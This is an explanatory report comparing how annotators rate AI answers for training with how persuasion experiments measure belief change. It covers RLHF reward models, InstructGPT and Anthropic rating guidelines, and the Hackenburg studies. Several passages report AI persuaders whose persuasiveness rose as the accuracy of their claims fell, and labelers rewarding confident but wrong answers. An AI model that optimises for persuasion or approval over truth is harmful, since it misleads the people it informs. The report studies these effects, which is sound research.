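# Judging an AI response on a user's behalf and being persuaded by it: what ratings and persuasion experiments each measure

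## What is the difference between rating an answer for a user and being persuaded by it?

Developers of AI chat systems pay people, called annotators or raters, to read and judge the systems' answers, and then train the systems on those judgements. Each judgement, called a label, is usually a choice of the better of two responses and sometimes a score for a single response. Researchers who study persuasion also show people text from AI systems, but they ask what readers personally believe before and after reading it.

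A rater often judges an AI's answer on behalf of the stranger who wrote the request, while a participant in a persuasion study speaks only for herself. The two are easy to confuse because both procedures record a reaction to an AI's words, and because a good answer to many questions leaves the user believing something true. But people routinely judge the quality of a text separately from whether they agree with it. A teacher, for example, can give a high mark to an essay whose thesis she rejects.

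### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made such labels important. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Then they collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the responses people will rate higher. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

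OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard early example of training a language model on human ratings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, which gave six comparisons for four responses and thirty-six for nine. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, which took in a prompt and a response and returned one number. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers in place of a human rater. The criteria the contractors used to rank responses therefore affected far more text than they read.

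RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence. Lambert describes it alongside newer training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. No program can check whether a city ought to charge drivers for entering its centre, so training on requests of that kind still depends on somebody's judgement of the answer.

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

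P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. A pair contributes a loss of about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, in which case the pair has a larger effect on the model's update.

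The formula has a term for each response but none for the person choosing or for anyone they might be choosing for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that a single number determines preferences and that there are no annotator effects, and adds that practice often violates them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes labelling as an annotator indicating which response they prefer, which leaves open whether they prefer it for themselves or for the user. Suppose one rater picks response A because it changed her mind, and another picks it because it would help the user, though he disagrees with all of it. Both choices enter the data as the same prompt with the same winner and loser, so they push the reward model in the same direction.

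*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a related objection. It argues that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference, and that newer methods without a separate reward model still lack a "theory of whose preferences count". This objection concerns disagreement between raters. The problem of standpoint is separate, because even a single rater with perfectly steady tastes could answer either for herself or for the user.

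Annotation guidelines, the written instructions that tell raters what to judge and for whom, therefore need to specify whose standpoint raters should take. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told annotators to rely "solely on your own opinion". This is a first-person stance, in which raters report their own belief, attitude or preference. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) required outside annotators to assess conversations "as if they were the users", which is a third-person stance. Raters who take it judge what would be good, true or convincing for somebody else. Guidelines often don't specify a stance. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make the role of annotators' judgements explicit, and that vague instructions probably leave the reward model with a mixture of answers to different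 questions.

### One answer, two measurements

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Answer A explains how such a charge works, who ends up paying it and what the city could do with the money, and it supports the charge. Answer B gives a few vague sentences about traffic being complicated. Under the guidelines, a rater must choose the answer that serves that user better. She picks A, and that choice is the complete label.

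A participant in a persuasion study reads only answer A. She rates her agreement with the charge at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 beforehand and at 55 afterwards. Some or all of that rise might have happened without answer A, because people's answers can drift when a researcher asks the same question twice. Researchers therefore compare readers with a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recorded people's agreement with British policy proposals before and after a conversation, and compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Attitude change here means the change in a person's stated belief that a message causes, estimated by comparison with such a group. One person can produce a label by judging two texts against each other, but estimating attitude change requires comparing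 groups of people.

In this report, "approval" means rating a response as good, or as the better of two, regardless of what one comes to believe. "Adoption" means coming to believe the claims a response makes.

The two can happen together. The rater finds answer A clear and well argued, rates it higher, and notices that she now thinks the charge is a good idea, though she didn't ten minutes ago.

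In a different request, the user has to speak in favour of the charge at a council meeting and wants a three-minute speech. The rater thinks the charge is unfair to people who cannot afford to live near their work, and the speech does not change her mind. But she rates it highly because it is well made and is what the user asked for. Approving of the speech without being persuaded by it is an ordinary skill here, one that speechwriters and defence lawyers regularly need.

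A rater can also be persuaded by a response she rates poorly. For example, a user writes that a charge for driving into the city centre cannot reduce traffic, because everyone who drives there has to. The response calls the user ignorant, then points out that some of those trips are errands people could run at another hour or by bus, and that the streets would be clearer even if only those drivers stayed away. The rater had shared the user's assumption and immediately gives it up, but she gives the response a low score because it insults the person it should be helping.

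Answer B, the vague one, doesn't change her opinion, and she rates it the worse of the two.

A rater whose agreement with the policy was already at 95 can approve of answer A and accept every word of it without changing her mind, because she already believed it. In the data, she looks the same as a rater who admired the answer but rejected its conclusion. A reader can also accept only part of an answer. Someone may accept answer A's factual claims about traffic but stay at 40 because her objection was always about fairness, and a study that measures only agreement with the policy will miss the beliefs she did adopt.

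### Why two questions about one text can measure different things

In social science, a construct is what a measurement is meant to capture, as distinct from the question or scale used to measure it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes constructs as abstractions that nobody can observe directly. In one of its examples, researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from something observable, such as income, and the assumptions behind that inference may be wrong.

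Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. Each may be consistent from one session to the next, so asking the same people twice will not expose the problem. The argument extends to a rater who is asked "which answer is better for this user?" but reports which one persuaded her. Her labels could be stable and sincere, but they would measure how persuasive she found the answers instead of how good she thinks they are for the user.

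In the driving charge example, the rater's choice is meant to measure how well an answer serves the user, and the 0–100 scale is meant to measure the participant's own attitude. The two results can differ without either person having been careless. Researchers who claim that both measure the same thing should show evidence that the two are correlated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, lists this test as convergent validity. Even a correlation would be weak evidence, since clear writing could plausibly raise both.

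A study can put both kinds of question to the same reader. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed annotators an AI answer beside one from a real discussion platform and asked which looked more like a real user's writing and which they would prefer to like or endorse, with instructions to treat these as separate judgements. Neither question measures whether annotators adopted what an answer said, but the design shows that adding a question to measure something else takes little extra effort.

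In a 2019 public debate, the audience moved towards one speaker's position but rated the other speaker as more informative. IBM's Project Debater, an AI system built to argue with people, spoke for subsidising preschools, and the champion debater Harish Natarajan spoke against. The winner was whoever changed more minds. *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reported that agreement with subsidies fell from 79% to 62% of the audience and disagreement rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. But 58% of the audience said Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge of the topic, against 20% for Natarajan, according to *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) in the student newspaper Felix.

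Agreement fell by 17 points, and a fifth of the audience credited Natarajan with teaching them more, so those people alone could in principle account for the whole shift. The totals therefore cannot show whether people who learned more from the machine were persuaded by Natarajan. That would take a record of both answers from each person. The audience was also unusual, made up of journalists, technology insiders and software engineers at an IBM conference (Fortune, 2019), and there was no control group.

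### Convincing me, convincing the user, serving the user

A rater judging an answer could be asking whether it convinces her, whether it would convince the user, or whether it would serve the user. Words such as "better" or "convincing" do little to distinguish these questions.

Suppose the rater has studied transport economics and the user drives a delivery van. An answer that invents a figure for the fall in traffic in another city would not convince the rater, who knows the figure is false, but it might well convince the user and would serve him badly. A dense argument about the price of scarce road space might convince the rater but be too hard for the user to follow. An answer that works out what the charge would cost him each week, and tells him which exemptions to ask the council about, could serve him very well without changing either person's opinion of the charge.

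A rater can report, though imperfectly, whether an answer convinces her by stating her own belief. When she judges whether it would convince the user, she is making a prediction, which a researcher could check by giving him the answer and measuring his agreement. Measuring anyone's agreement isn't enough to determine whether the answer would serve the user, because that depends on what he needs and on whether the claims are true.

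Rating an answer from your own point of view is also different from saying whether it convinces you. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive, and a person can prefer to receive an answer without believing it.

In practice, the questions are hard to separate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A confident tone can also make a rater think the answer would help the user. The economist probably won't believe the invented traffic figure. But a rater who has never thought about road charges has to decide whether the figure is true before she can decide whether the answer serves the van driver, and the answer may be her only evidence.

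## How do persuasion experiments measure a change in someone's own belief?

Persuasion researchers estimate attitude change by comparing people who encountered an argument with a control group who didn't. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind, in which AI systems competed with human persuaders. Most steps in the first experiment, Study 1, are meant to rule out other explanations for a change in people's answers.

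### One participant's conversation

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant used three scales from 0 to 100 to rate one of ten stances on British policy. The average of the three ratings was her attitude score.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives the exact wording of a similar set of questions. One stance was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated how strongly they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers subtracted the "bad idea" rating from 100 and then averaged the three numbers. Someone who answers 40, 70 and 45 therefore scores (40 + 30 + 45) / 3, or about 38. Reversing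 one question limits the influence of people who agree with everything. For example, someone who puts 80 on all three scales scores 60 instead of 80.

In Study 1, a web application randomly assigned each participant to talk to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters each held about five practice conversations beforehand and competed for £1,000 cash bonuses. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

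The two sides took turns typing, and the participant could stop after the second turn. Across the first three experiments, the median persuasive conversation had 6 turns and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from pasting in text written by an AI. After the conversation, the participant answered the same three questions again.

### Why one person's change is not an effect

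Suppose her score rises from 38 to 50. Some of that rise may be the kind of drift that a control group measures. She may have thought harder about the policy the second time, or her first answer may have been unusually low for her, in which case her second would tend to be higher anyway.

The control participants in Study 1 talked to an AI too, so the comparison also removes any effect of spending several minutes chatting with one. In the *Levers* study, these neutral conversations covered subjects such as dogs, office work and printed books.

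A control group is only useful if its members resemble the people in the other groups. If participants could choose their conversation, those who chose to argue about carbon emissions might be more curious or more willing to change their minds than those who chose to chat about dogs. The groups would then differ before the conversations began. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between them, and these tend to shrink as the groups grow.

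Participants who leave partway through can bias the comparison. In Study 1, 5.0% of the participants who had found a partner never gave a final attitude score, and fewer dropped out of the AI and control conditions than out of the human ones. If the participants most irritated by a human persuader left early, the humans would look more persuasive than they were. Dropout could also make them look less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who was missing, and the AI systems were still more persuasive than the humans.

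The control group can't remove every distortion. People who have just heard fourteen minutes of argument for a policy can guess which way the researchers expect them to move, and they may answer accordingly. People in the control group, who chatted about dogs, get no such hint, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove this effect.

### Calculating the effect

The group means below are invented, but they reproduce the effects that the researchers reported.

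| Conversation | Mean before | Mean after | Rise | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral topic (control) | 50.0 | 52.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Elite debater | 50.0 | 60.3 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| AI persuader | 50.0 | 64.9 | 14.9 | 12.9 |

All three groups start at 50, and the control group ends at 52.0. The effect of talking to a debater is therefore 60.3 − 52.0 = 8.3 points. The effect of talking to the AI is 64.9 − 52.0 = 12.9 points, which is 4.6 points larger. Counting the AI group's full rise of 14.9 points as the effect would overstate it by the two points that the control group also gained.

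Real groups rarely start at the same score. Suppose the AI group had started at 51 by chance and finished at 65.8. It would finish 13.8 points above the control group, but part of that gap would come from its higher starting score. If each extra point before the conversation is associated with an extra 0.9 points afterwards, the higher start accounts for 0.9 points of the gap, and the effect is again 12.9 points.

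The researchers made this correction with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on an outcome at once:

post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)

The formula predicts the final attitude score ("post") from the initial score, the policy issue, the type of conversation, and how many conversations the participant had already held. The terms in brackets account for some persuaders getting better results than others, and some participants giving higher scores whoever they talk to. These terms are necessary because many people took part more than once (6,923 people held 18,978 conversations across the four experiments). Treating every conversation as if it came from a different person would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

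Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the elite debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and that the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. This lead depends somewhat on how they fitted the model, and was 6.0 points in Study 1 when they estimated the AI effect separately for each experiment. In a later experiment, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm moved people 6.9 points further than control, and AI moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

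The effects these experiments report are averages, so they can't show whether any particular participant was persuaded. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved 8 points, or that one person in ten moved 80 points and nobody else moved.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come largely from how much text they could produce. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in Study 2, its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with debaters who had since received coaching. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to about 12.

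A written message can also persuade people without a conversation. In the *Levers* study, people who read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved 6.1 points relative to control, and those who had a conversation with the same model moved 2.9 points more. Reading a finished text is closer to what annotators usually do.

### How long the change lasted

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the three experiments on policy attitudes, 2,782 people repeated their ratings, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

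The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or by participants saying what they thought was wanted. This is a fair argument for the 1.9 points that remained, but a weaker one for the other 11, which could have been real changes of mind that faded or, in part, politeness that participants had no reason to keep up. *Levers*, an earlier study, found slower decay over a shorter period, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after one month.

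### Donations as a behavioural outcome

Participants can move a slider from 40 to 55 without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment the researchers replaced the attitude score with a decision about money. Participants talked to an AI, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI about a neutral topic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

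Participants who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Compared with the canvassers, the AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 pence.

This experiment also used random assignment and a control group, but there was no earlier donation to compare with. The researchers instead adjusted for participants' pre-conversation support for the charity and willingness to give.

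Compared with a slider rating, a donation is stronger evidence that a conversation had a real consequence, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's belief. A participant may have already believed that Save the Children does good work and only needed a reason to act that day, or she may have given because refusing felt mean. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The stakes were also small, and when participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

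### What the attitude score leaves out

The researchers measured movement towards the stance they had assigned to the persuader. A persuader who argued equally well for the opposite stance would have moved people just as far the other way, so an effect of 8.3 points is not evidence that either side was right.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the factual claims people heard were mostly true, using an automated system that extracted the claims and searched the web for evidence. Across the different groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers did not randomise accuracy, so these figures don't show what would happen if a persuader told only the truth, but they give no sign that participants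 were less persuaded when the claims were false.

The score also doesn't measure whether the participant is better off. Someone who supports a policy after hearing 37 claims about it may understand it better, or may have lost track of their objections. The researchers suggest that AI persuasion might leave citizens better informed, or might give them more information than they can sort through. In the donation experiment, a participant who gave away 60 pence had that much less money, and the amount donated doesn't show whether she was glad she gave it.

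A participant might change her mind and still tell a friend not to bother with the conversation because it was tiring or one-sided, or she might recommend a conversation she enjoyed that didn't change her views. The researchers collected participants' ratings of their conversation partners but did not include them in the attitude score.

### Training a model on belief change

In the experiments so far, researchers used belief change to compare persuaders after the conversations. The *Levers* study also used it as a label, like a rater's choice between two answers. The study covered 76,977 participants, 707 political stances and 19 language models, the newest from the first half of 2025.

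Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from the first stage of that study, in which an AI tried to persuade participants who stated their attitudes before and after. They cut each conversation into partial versions that ended after the first turn, the second turn and so on. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. This was a reward model, but it predicted how much people's attitudes would change instead of which response they would rate higher.

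The training data included some measures of approval. To keep the model from fitting the data too closely, the researchers also trained it to predict whether the participant had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what she would write next, and how she would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. But they judged the model by its predictions of persuasion.

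An individual's change is a noisy label because, as explained above, some of it would have happened anyway. This is less of a problem for choosing between replies than for estimating an effect. If a participant's rating would have risen by two points whatever the AI wrote, those two points raise the expected score of every possible reply equally, so the ranking of replies stays the same. A more serious risk is that the reward model learns to predict which people are easy to persuade instead of which replies persuade them. The researchers therefore needed a new randomised experiment to find out whether the reward model worked.

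In that experiment, the AI wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Unlike the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, this procedure did not change the language model that wrote the replies.

Selection by the reward model increased the persuasive effect of two open-source Llama models by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3, or almost a third. It made the smaller of the two at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that commercial developers had already trained extensively, the gain averaged only 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8 across two experiments, one of which found no gain.

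The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were too alike for choosing the best of 12 to help much. This is plausible. If the scores of 12 replies follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the possible gain is proportional to how much the replies differ in persuasiveness.

The researchers also tried a simpler use of the same signal. They selected conversations after which participants' attitudes were higher than their initial views and backgrounds would predict, and trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of them. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that a large unexplained rise is partly luck, so some of the selected conversations may not have persuaded the participant.

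### What happened to accuracy

Choosing replies by predicted belief change made the Llama models less accurate. The share of their factual claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but barely changed persuasiveness. On a test of 198 messages, the automated fact-checker's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

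A drop of about two points is small, and it doesn't show that false claims persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that idea directly by instructing one model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than the same model with ordinary instructions to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

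The researchers conclude that persuasive AI conversations work mainly by supplying a lot of information, and that the errors are probably a by-product. The reward model did favour replies with more claims, adding 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models. But when the researchers compared different sets of instructions, each additional claim went with only about 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the reward model was presumably also selecting for something else.

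Even if false claims don't make a reply more persuasive, a label that records only belief change does not directly penalize them. A reply with four true claims and a reply with three true claims and one invented claim will get the same score if they change people's beliefs equally. The *Levers* results show that developers can train on such a label, though whether they ever should is a separate question.

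The study found a larger drop in accuracy between two versions of GPT-4o than from using the reward model. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training between the two versions but had not published what it changed, so outsiders can't tell whether user approval or something else was responsible.

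Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions, personalisation and training would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The AI would make 22.5 factual claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be rated inaccurate instead of 16%. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

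## What do rating instructions ask annotators to judge, and for whom?

The reward model in the *Levers* study learned from changes in participants' own beliefs. Raters who label answers for training usually follow written instructions about what makes an answer good instead. These instructions can combine several standpoints, so a rater may have to switch between them while judging a single pair of answers.

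### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions that contractors followed in the final evaluation of InstructGPT. Contractors read a task that someone had submitted to OpenAI's API, which customers use to send text to its models, and judged whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless.

OpenAI defined helpfulness from the user's side. An output should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task". It should answer the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly, and it shouldn't assume that "football" means American football. Contractors therefore judge from a third-person stance, and one who thinks first of American football has to set that reading aside. They may also have to guess what the user meant, because the prompt is all they know about the user. Contractors marked 7.9% of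 the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, although they did not check every prompt for ambiguity.

To count as truthful, an output had to contain accurate information, and accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's standpoint. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the premise. An output also had to avoid misleading the user, and to judge that, a contractor must predict what the user would come to believe. Suppose an answer about the driving charge correctly reports that traffic fell in another city but omits that the city opened a new rail line the same month. Every sentence is accurate, but the user may still credit the charge with the whole fall. This part of the instructions therefore concerns what the user would adopt as a belief, not what the contractor would.

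The rule about harm also covers people other than the user. If two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, contractors had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an "end user". OpenAI used this term for the people the task would most affect in the real world, who may not include the person who wrote the prompt. Of the API prompts, 45.6% were requests to generate text, and one of OpenAI's sample prompts is for a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents. The user there is the advertiser, and the people most affected are presumably the parents. An advertisement that exaggerates a danger to children might be what the advertiser wants, but it might harm the parents who believe it. A contractor rating it has to judge how convincing parents would find it, then count that in its favor because it helps the advertiser and against it because it could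 harm the parents.

OpenAI told the contractor to decide borderline cases by asking herself "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help her with the task. She answers for herself, but hypothetically, since she probably has nothing to sell to parents. Her answer shows which output she approves of, not what she believes, and her own taste settles the close calls. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, three-quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, so their tastes may have differed from those of OpenAI's customers.

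OpenAI used separate instructions for a test in which the model continued the beginning of a sentence that might be rude or violent. Contractors first scored toxicity from 0 to 2, giving a 1 to text that was slightly toxic or that "could be considered toxic by some people", which required them to predict how others would react. They then ranked the outputs by how well they followed OpenAI's fixed instruction to continue the sentence in a respectful, plausible and non-toxic way, without considering any user's needs.

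### Different priorities in training and evaluation

OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, but in the final evaluation they usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness.

Suppose a user asks whether a driving charge would reduce traffic. Response C is clear and thorough but includes one invented figure, while response D is accurate but thin. A contractor labelling training data would probably choose C, but one doing the final evaluation would probably choose D. The evaluator could still choose C if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. OpenAI left the evaluator to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant.

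Both contractors would have followed their instructions, but the first contractor's labels mostly measure usefulness to the person asking, while the second's give more weight to accuracy and avoiding harm. OpenAI trained its reward model on labels of the first kind, covering 33,207 prompts, and evaluated the finished system with labels of the second kind. If evaluators marked the system down for inventing a figure, the system might have been doing what the training labels rewarded.

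OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project as it found confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure, so not all the training labels followed the same version. Ouyang and colleagues were considering ways to prioritize truthfulness in some training, such as teaching the model to refuse certain requests. They worried that this might make it refuse innocent requests too, and thought the right balance would differ between applications.

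### Anthropic's crowdworkers as users

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had Anthropic's crowdworkers hold the conversations themselves, so the workers did not have to imagine a user. Each worker asked the model for help with something and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

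OpenAI's contractors had detailed criteria but shifted between standpoints, whereas Anthropic's workers judged helpfulness from their own standpoint, with no fixed criterion. A worker who asks whether her city should charge drivers is much like a participant in a persuasion experiment, since she reads a reply to her own question and may change her mind. She can rate the reply that convinced her as more helpful without breaking any instruction. Another worker might prefer the reply that set out both sides and left her undecided.

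For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. A worker pretending to be a burglar would be helped most by clear instructions for opening a lock, but she should mark that reply as more harmful because she is judging on behalf of people outside the conversation. Workers can therefore judge helpfulness from their own standpoint as users, but not harm.

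### Wordings from 2025 and 2026

#### The answer you would prefer to receive

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared an answer that drew on stored information about them with one that did not. The researchers told them about this difference and added, "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user." The queries came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories and the stored information described their own lives, so the participants were themselves the users they were judging for.

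One participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The personalised answer put the main session at noon, because her profile listed that as her most productive time. She rated the general answer "much better" without explaining why. An outsider with access to her profile might well have chosen the personalised one.

The researchers also gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the query, the stored information and both answers, and asked it to predict which answer the user would prefer. On 291 comparisons in which participants had expressed a clear preference, the model chose the personalised answer 67.2% of the time, while the participants had chosen it 45.0% of the time. Its predictions were right in about 58% of cases, compared with 55% for always guessing the general answer. Asking the model which answer the user would prefer therefore produced quite different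 labels from asking the participants which they preferred.

People's reports of their own preferences weren't very stable either. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had originally called one answer much better, but in only 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. Asking people about their own preferences means they don't have to guess at a stranger's, but they may not have settled preferences to report.

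#### The answer you prefer out of four

Meta's researchers chose a first-person stance in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* because they wanted to measure how much people differ. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who each saw 20 prompts and chose their preferred response from four. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If raters had to choose for a typical user, many might pick the same reply, and the variation the researchers were looking for would disappear.

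Even a purely personal choice depends on the options available. When the researchers drew four responses from a single model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing survival values (the study's term for an emphasis on economic and physical security). Someone who wants a religious reply but sees four secular ones will still choose one of them. Her label then records which of the four she found least unsuitable, and the data don't show that she wanted something else.

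#### The answer you would like or endorse

Annotators in *Too Good to Be Real?* were shown AI and human answers and chose the one they would "prefer to like or endorse". People like answers online for many reasons, including humor, whereas endorsing an answer suggests agreement. An annotator could like a witty answer she thought was wrong but endorse a duller one, and she could record only one choice. Of the recent wordings described here, "endorse" is the closest to a question about whether annotators would adopt what an answer says.

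Annotators often preferred a different answer from the one they thought looked human-written. In 134 comparisons with unrevised AI answers, a majority thought the AI answer looked more human in 6.7% of pairs but preferred it in 60.4%. The majority's two choices differed in 56.7% of pairs. All 100 annotators came from one university and judged every pair, so the differences did not arise from asking different people the two questions. The researchers caution that putting both questions on one page may have influenced the answers. Annotators also weren't asked to distinguish liking an answer from endorsing it, so the result doesn't show that they did.

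#### The answer that suits a described person

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied how people informally test AI models on tasks of their own. Six graduate students compared answers to programming problems on behalf of a person described as either a beginner or an advanced developer. For each of seven qualities, such as clarity, they picked a winner or declared a tie.

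The researchers measured correctness separately, by running each program against tests. If only one of two programs passed, it won. Judgements of the other qualities decided the result only when both programs passed or both failed. This separates correctness from the other qualities, which raters would normally combine with it; in the researchers' survey of 51 AI users, 92% listed correctness among the things that mattered most to them in a response. The separation is probably not perfect, since a rater who notices a bug may also find the explanation around it less clear.

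Language models made most of the judgements in the study, and their preferences changed sharply with the person described. On the original benchmark problems, model judges comparing OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its smaller model GPT-OSS-20B preferred GPT-5.1 in 3% of comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions and the smaller model long, tutor-like ones. The students checked only 32 comparisons across the study, but on the original problems they agreed with the model judges 89% of the time.

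Changing the person described in the instructions can therefore almost reverse a label. But the researchers wrote preferences into each description and assigned a weight to each quality, so a judge who was told that a beginner wants explanations already knew much of how to judge, as well as whom to judge for. Raters in a typical comparison see only a stranger's prompt and have to decide both for themselves.

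### What each wording asks for

The table lists what raters would record if they followed each wording exactly. Experiments that vary the wording can test whether raters do this.

| Source | Wording, quoted or in summary | Standpoint | Criterion | Resulting construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, helpfulness | Follows "the user's intention" and helps with the task | The person who wrote the prompt | Success at the task, with examples | Predicted usefulness to a stranger |
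| InstructGPT, harm | More likely to harm "an end user" | The people the task affects most | Likelihood of harm | Predicted harm to others |
| InstructGPT, borderline cases | The output "you" would "rather receive" | The rater, imagined as a customer | Left open | The rater's own approval |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | The more helpful reply in the worker's own conversation | The rater, who is the user | Left to the worker | Approval by the person who asked |
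| Anthropic, harmlessness | The more harmful reply | Mostly people outside the conversation | Left to the worker | The worker's idea of harm |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | The preferred response out of four | The rater | Personal preference | Personal preference among the options shown |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The response "you would prefer to receive as a user" | The rater, who is the user | Overall preference | Approval of an answer to one's own query |
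| *Too Good to Be Real?* | The answer you would "prefer to like or endorse" | The rater, as a reader | Liking or endorsing | A mixture of approval and agreement |
| Itzhak and colleagues | The better answer for a described programmer | The person described | Seven qualities, with correctness scored separately | Predicted fit to that person |

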